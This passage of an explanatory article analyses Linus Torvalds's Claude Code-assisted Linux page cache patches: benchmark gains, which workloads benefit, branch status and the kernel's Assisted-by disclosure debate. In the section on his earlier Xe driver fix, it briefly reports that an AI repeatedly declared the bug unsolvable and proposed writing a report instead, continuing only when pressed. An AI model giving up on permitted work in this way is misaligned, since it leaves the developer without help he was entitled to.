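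A gain of that size is conceivable on a large server, where the cache line has further to travel and more cores access it. On Gladyshev's EPYC server, 97 threads on the unpatched kernel completed 1.62 million reads per second, while a single thread completed 1.08 million. If all 97 could read as fast as the single thread, they would complete about 105 million per second, or 65 times as many. A 23-fold gain would require only about a third of that. The figure may therefore come from a different machine, or it may measure something other than throughput. Until somebody identifies the test, the figure is weak evidence about the patches.

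Apart from this number, all the reported results come from the same laptop. Rudra confirms that Torvalds ran the measurements himself, and nobody else appears to have published any for the series.

### How often a program has to read

The threads in the benchmark do nothing between reads. Threads in real programs also process the data, and they aren't competing for the count while they do.

The laptop's results allow a rough estimate of how quickly this reduces the gain. On the old path, eight threads completed about one read every 98 nanoseconds in total, however many of them were waiting, so that is roughly how long each read occupies the cache line. A standard queueing model then predicts the throughput of eight threads that also spend some time on other work after each read:

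| Other work per read | Old path (million reads/s) | New path (million reads/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 31.5 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 µs | 10.0 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| 0.3 µs | 9.2 | 14.4 | 1.6 times |
| 1 µs | 5.6 | 6.4 | 14% |
| 10 µs | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1% |

The first row only reproduces the measurement, because the model uses that measurement as its starting point. The four-thread test is a better check. For that test, the model predicts 9.6 million reads per second on the old path, which is within the range Torvalds measured.

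On this laptop, a program whose threads each work for 10 microseconds between reads would gain almost nothing from the patches. A web server usually spends longer than that on a single request.

Torvalds turned off some security mitigations, which makes the patches look better than they would on an ordinary installation. If switching them back on added 0.1 microseconds to every read in the same table, the gain would fall from 3.1-fold to 2.3-fold. The actual effect depends on which ones he turned off.

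### Other files, longer reads and larger machines

The single-threaded result, a gain of about 11%, is the best guide to what threads gain when they read different files and so do not compete for a count.

Longer reads should gain less than short ones because copying takes up more of their time. In Shutsemau's test with separate files, reading 4 KiB took about 50 nanoseconds longer than reading one byte. Adding this difference to the laptop's figures would reduce the gain with eight threads to about 2.6-fold, assuming the new path accepts reads of this length. Reads that have to wait for the drive gain nothing.

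The gain could be much larger on servers. On Torvalds's laptop, the old path did not get slower as he added threads, but Gladyshev's servers completed fewer reads with all their cores busy than with five threads. A server would therefore reach the old path's limit at a lower rate, perhaps 1 to 2 million reads per second instead of 10 million, so more programs could reach that limit.

The benchmark also leaves out the drawback of delayed reuse, because the file stayed in the cache while the threads were reading it.

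### Programs that would not take the new path

Tom's Hardware mentions shared libraries, databases and web servers as cases where many processors may read the same file. Much of that reading does not go through the code that Torvalds tested:

- **Shared libraries:** When a program starts, it reads a short header from each library and then maps the rest into its address space. After that, it uses the library's memory directly, without calling the kernel for each access. Resolving page faults in mapped files is a separate part of the kernel.
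- **Web servers:** Many of them send files with `sendfile`, which passes cached pages to the network without copying them to the program. The network card may read a page long after the call has returned, so the kernel needs a reference to keep the page in place.
- **Databases:** Some bypass the page cache or map their files. Others do use ordinary reads, and these are the likeliest of the three to benefit.

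Even a database may gain less than the benchmark suggests if all its threads read through the same open file. The kernel keeps a reference count for each open file, separate from the folio's, and every read through a shared open file normally raises and lowers it. The patches remove the contention on the folio, but the threads would still compete for the cache line that holds the open file's count.

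Torvalds's threads probably avoided this by opening the file separately. If they had shared one open file, the second counter should have caused far more than 0.08% of the load HITMs. Each thread in Gladyshev's benchmark also opens the file itself before reading, as the loop in *[PATCH v5 0/2] mm* shows.

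## How the patches were made with Claude Code, and what has become of the branch

In the part of the commit message that Linuxiac quotes, Torvalds lists the code, the test programs, the review behind his list of problems and the first draft of the message as work done with Claude Code "under my direction". He adds that the measurements "were run on my machine".

Claude Code is a program that runs on a developer's computer and sends text to one of Anthropic's language models. The developer describes a task, and the model reads the relevant files, edits them, compiles the result and tries again if something fails.

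The same assistant wrote the code, the tests and the review. If it overlooked a way that a folio can leave the cache, it probably didn't test it and could easily have missed it again in the review. The review was still useful, since its list of unresolved problems takes up much of the commit message. But the only independent check was Torvalds's reading, and he hasn't said how closely he read the code.

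He also hasn't published which model he used, what he asked it to do or how many attempts it needed. The words "first draft" suggest that he edited the message afterwards, but it isn't known how much of the code he rewrote.

### What Torvalds told other maintainers

Torvalds described some of the work at the Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that attacks the kernel's use of AI, quotes LWN's report on the meeting at length. Torvalds said he had spent several months trying out a large language model (LLM) on a separate project, but had first used one on the kernel the week before, when he had it revise an old patch. He said he planned to post the resulting series at some point and no longer wanted to work without an LLM.

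The quoted passages name neither the patch nor Claude Code, but the timing makes it likely that he meant the page cache series. If so, the kernel work itself took a couple of weeks at most. The old patch could be the one from February 2024, which PCWPlus' *A Linux alkotója is lelkesen fejleszt AI segítségével* mentions as his earlier outline of a fix, or the 2025 patch he developed with Shutsemau. In either case, "revise" would understate the change, because the new series changes how memory is freed and neither earlier patch did.

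Preparing the tool took much longer. Torvalds said he had needed six months to set it up so that it did not give bad answers. He ends every session with a cleanup pass, a couple of hours long, that checks, for example, that the comments still match the code. A free account does not allow that much use. He resisted suggestions that he publish the material he had built up, saying that each developer had to go through the process separately. So another developer could not repeat the experiment under the same conditions, even with the same model.

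Torvalds said he liked, for example, that the tool can find and fix all the code that calls a function after he changes it. LPAR's author answered that any decent code editor, or a short script, can do the same. That is true when a function is only renamed. This series, though, changes the rule for when memory may be reused. A script can list the places that remove a folio, but somebody has to work out whether the new rule holds at each one.

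The separate project was probably a guitar pedal that Torvalds builds as a hobby. It's FOSS's *Even Linux Creator Linus Torvalds is Using AI to Code in 2026* (2026) reports that he had used Google's coding tool Antigravity to write a Python program that displays audio samples for it. He said he knew little about Python. On Friday, October 9, the day before the date on the page cache commit, he told a conference audience in Prague that he used AI "to do the things that I'm bad at", according to Rudra. The page cache series was a different kind of use, because he has worked on the kernel's memory management for more than thirty years and could judge the result much better than he could judge the Python program.

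### A branch next to mainline

Torvalds made the eight patches public by adding a branch, `noref-filemap-read-with-llm`, to the repository that Linux releases come from. The repository uses Git, a system that stores a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit records a set of changes and the earlier commit they build on. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in one such chain, and a repository can hold many branches. Torvalds makes releases from the branch called `master`, also known as mainline. Adding the new branch did not change `master`, so the new branch is not part of Linux.

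A link to the October commit is easy to mistake for a link to a change in Linux itself, because the address of a commit on the kernel's website contains the name of the repository, whichever branch the commit belongs to.

| | Mainline | The side branch |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the code | Eventually, nearly everyone who uses Linux | Only people who download the branch by name and build a kernel from it |
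| Review beforehand | Usually on a public mailing list, then by the maintainer of that part of the kernel | None required |
| Testing | Many companies, volunteers and automatic systems | Whatever Torvalds and curious developers choose to do |
| Later changes | New commits go on top, and old ones stay as they are | Torvalds can replace or delete the commits at any time |

A memory management patch normally starts on a mailing list. Once other developers have reviewed it, Morton adds it to his collection, which goes into a shared test version of the next kernel. He sends the collection to Torvalds during the merge window, the roughly two weeks after a release when new features enter mainline. Torvalds could skip these steps and merge his own branch, but his plan to post the series suggests he means to take the usual route, at least at first.

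### After October 10

The branch starts from Linux 7.3-rc6, when 7.3 was almost finished. Torvalds accepts mainly bug fixes at that stage, so a new way of reading files could have entered Linux 7.4 at the earliest. The first news reports appeared on October 12. A day later, Golberg (2026) noted in *Le créateur de Linux a utilisé Claude Code* that nothing had yet been merged.

The merge window for 7.4 was open by about October 20. Kernel Dispatch's *Richer coredumps, faster opens, and io_uring hardening land in mainline* (2026) summarises 286 commits that entered mainline on October 19 and 20, and its highlights include faster opening of files and several XFS fixes. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux Kernel Daily* (2026) counts 1,291 commits for the following day, with work on Btrfs, security and the scheduler near the top. Neither day's highlights include the page cache series.

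The series is very unlikely to be in 7.4, although two days of highlights are weak evidence about a whole merge window, and Torvalds also added some code late. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that he left this code out of the first release candidate, which was already the largest ever, and put it into the second. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) describes many AI-assisted changes in that second candidate, but these were bug fixes. News sites in several languages had covered the series while it was only an experiment, so they would probably have noticed if Torvalds had merged it.

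The next merge window opens when 7.4 is finished, which would be in the second half of December 2026 on the usual schedule. The series will need updating by then, because two and a half months of other changes will have gone into mainline since 7.3-rc6.

As of early December there was no sign that Torvalds had posted the series for review or revised the branch. Tom's Hardware wrote that he had "posted" a patch, but it was describing the development branch. Memory management developers do not appear to have commented publicly on the new code. The earlier debate is the best guide to what they might say. Hildenbrand favoured delayed freeing and Wilcox thought it too risky, but neither had seen an implementation.

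### Whether it was his first AI-assisted kernel work

Torvalds had already credited an AI with helping on a kernel fix in August, but Tom's Hardware called this series his first AI-assisted patch to the kernel, and Developpez repeated the claim in *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif*.

That fix was for Xe, the driver for recent Intel graphics hardware. The driver was treating a reserved part of the card's memory as free for general use. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* reports that Torvalds restarted the machine 18 times before finding a one-line fix, which was due to appear in Linux 7.3 and in updates to older versions. He did not name the AI tool. In the commit message, which Willison (2026) quotes, Torvalds called it "a debug session from hell" and credited the AI with much of the grunt work. The AI had said several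 times that the problem was unsolvable and proposed writing a report instead, but when he insisted, it kept adding debugging code and analysing the output. He let it write the main part of the commit message.

This also conflicts with his remark at the summit that he had not used an LLM on the kernel until the week before. He may have been thinking only of writing code, since the AI mainly helped to find the fault in August but wrote eight patches in October. The series may therefore be his first substantial kernel code produced with AI, but it is not his first AI-assisted kernel patch.

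A second branch, `assoc-array-fixes`, appeared in Torvalds's repository a day after the page cache branch. Its name refers to a kernel library that stores pointers in a tree and lets readers search it under RCU while other threads change it, as Howells explained in the commit that added it. How Torvalds wrote the fixes is not publicly known, though using AI would fit his remark that he no longer wanted to work without an LLM. Because this branch came later, it doesn't affect which work was first.

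### The Assisted-by tag

When Torvalds made the commit, the kernel's written rules required developers to disclose help from AI. A commit message usually ends with short lines called tags. The most important is Signed-off-by, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Assisted-by is a newer tag for AI tools.

*[PATCH v2] docs*, a proposal from December 2025, set out the original format for naming the assistant, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Developers did not have to list ordinary tools such as compilers and editors. The requirement took effect in January 2026, according to Developpez's *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA*. *[PATCH] docs*, written for the guide to submitting patches, covered "any sort of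 advanced coding tool" and warned that leaving out the tag could impede a patch's acceptance.

Developers began to weaken the rule within months. On July 1, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet, who handles the kernel's documentation, replied that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying patches, and asked whether the shorter form would end that practice. The short form was in use by October, so a correctly tagged commit would no longer show which Claude model Torvalds had used.

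In September, *coding assistants*, the kernel's instructions for AI tools, still required an assistant that fixes a bug to add the Assisted-by tag. The assistant must not add Signed-off-by, because only a person can take responsibility for the code.

At the October summit, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. They still wanted to know how a developer had made a patch, but preferred to read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches on the mailing list. Unlike a tag, a cover letter does not automatically become part of the permanent history.

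The developer Sasha Levin then proposed the necessary changes to the documentation and to the script that checks patches for mistakes. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), the main argument for removing the tag was that maintainers could learn almost nothing from its absence, because some contributors did not know about the rule and others ignored it. About 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, carried the tag, but developers believed that many more had involved AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels and had previously wanted to keep the tag, now supported removing the tag.

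Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, objected that clear expectations about AI were useful even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that the kernel project might as well forbid compilers and make developers prove their understanding in assembly code. He wanted people to understand what they submitted, whatever tools they used. His reply did not quite address Pinchart's point, since developers can be required to disclose a tool and still be allowed to use it.

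Some headlines treated the tag's removal as complete, including Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) on October 15 and Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) two days later. But Linuxiac pointed out on October 16 that the change had support but had not been merged, and the headline of an article by Antipov on October 26 still put it in the future tense. Removing the tag would leave a separate document on generated content in place. In July, during an earlier discussion about dropping the tag, a developer pointed out that this document also asks contributors to disclose their use of such tools.

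LPAR argues that the change is legally dangerous. Material generated by AI cannot be copyrighted in the United States, and anyone registering a partly generated work there has to identify the human contribution. If nobody can tell the human work from the generated work, the post argues, the kernel's licence becomes unenforceable and companies can keep their own versions of Linux private. The post concedes that the courts have not settled these questions. The tag would have been poor evidence anyway, because it did not mark which lines came from an AI and most commits did not have it.

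It is not clear whether the eight page cache patches carried the tag, because Linuxiac and Rudra report only the disclosure in the text of the commit message. The rule applied to submitted patches, and Torvalds had not submitted these. His disclosure was also more informative than "Assisted-by: LLM", since he named the tool and listed the tasks it had done, much as the maintainers now want developers to do in a cover letter.
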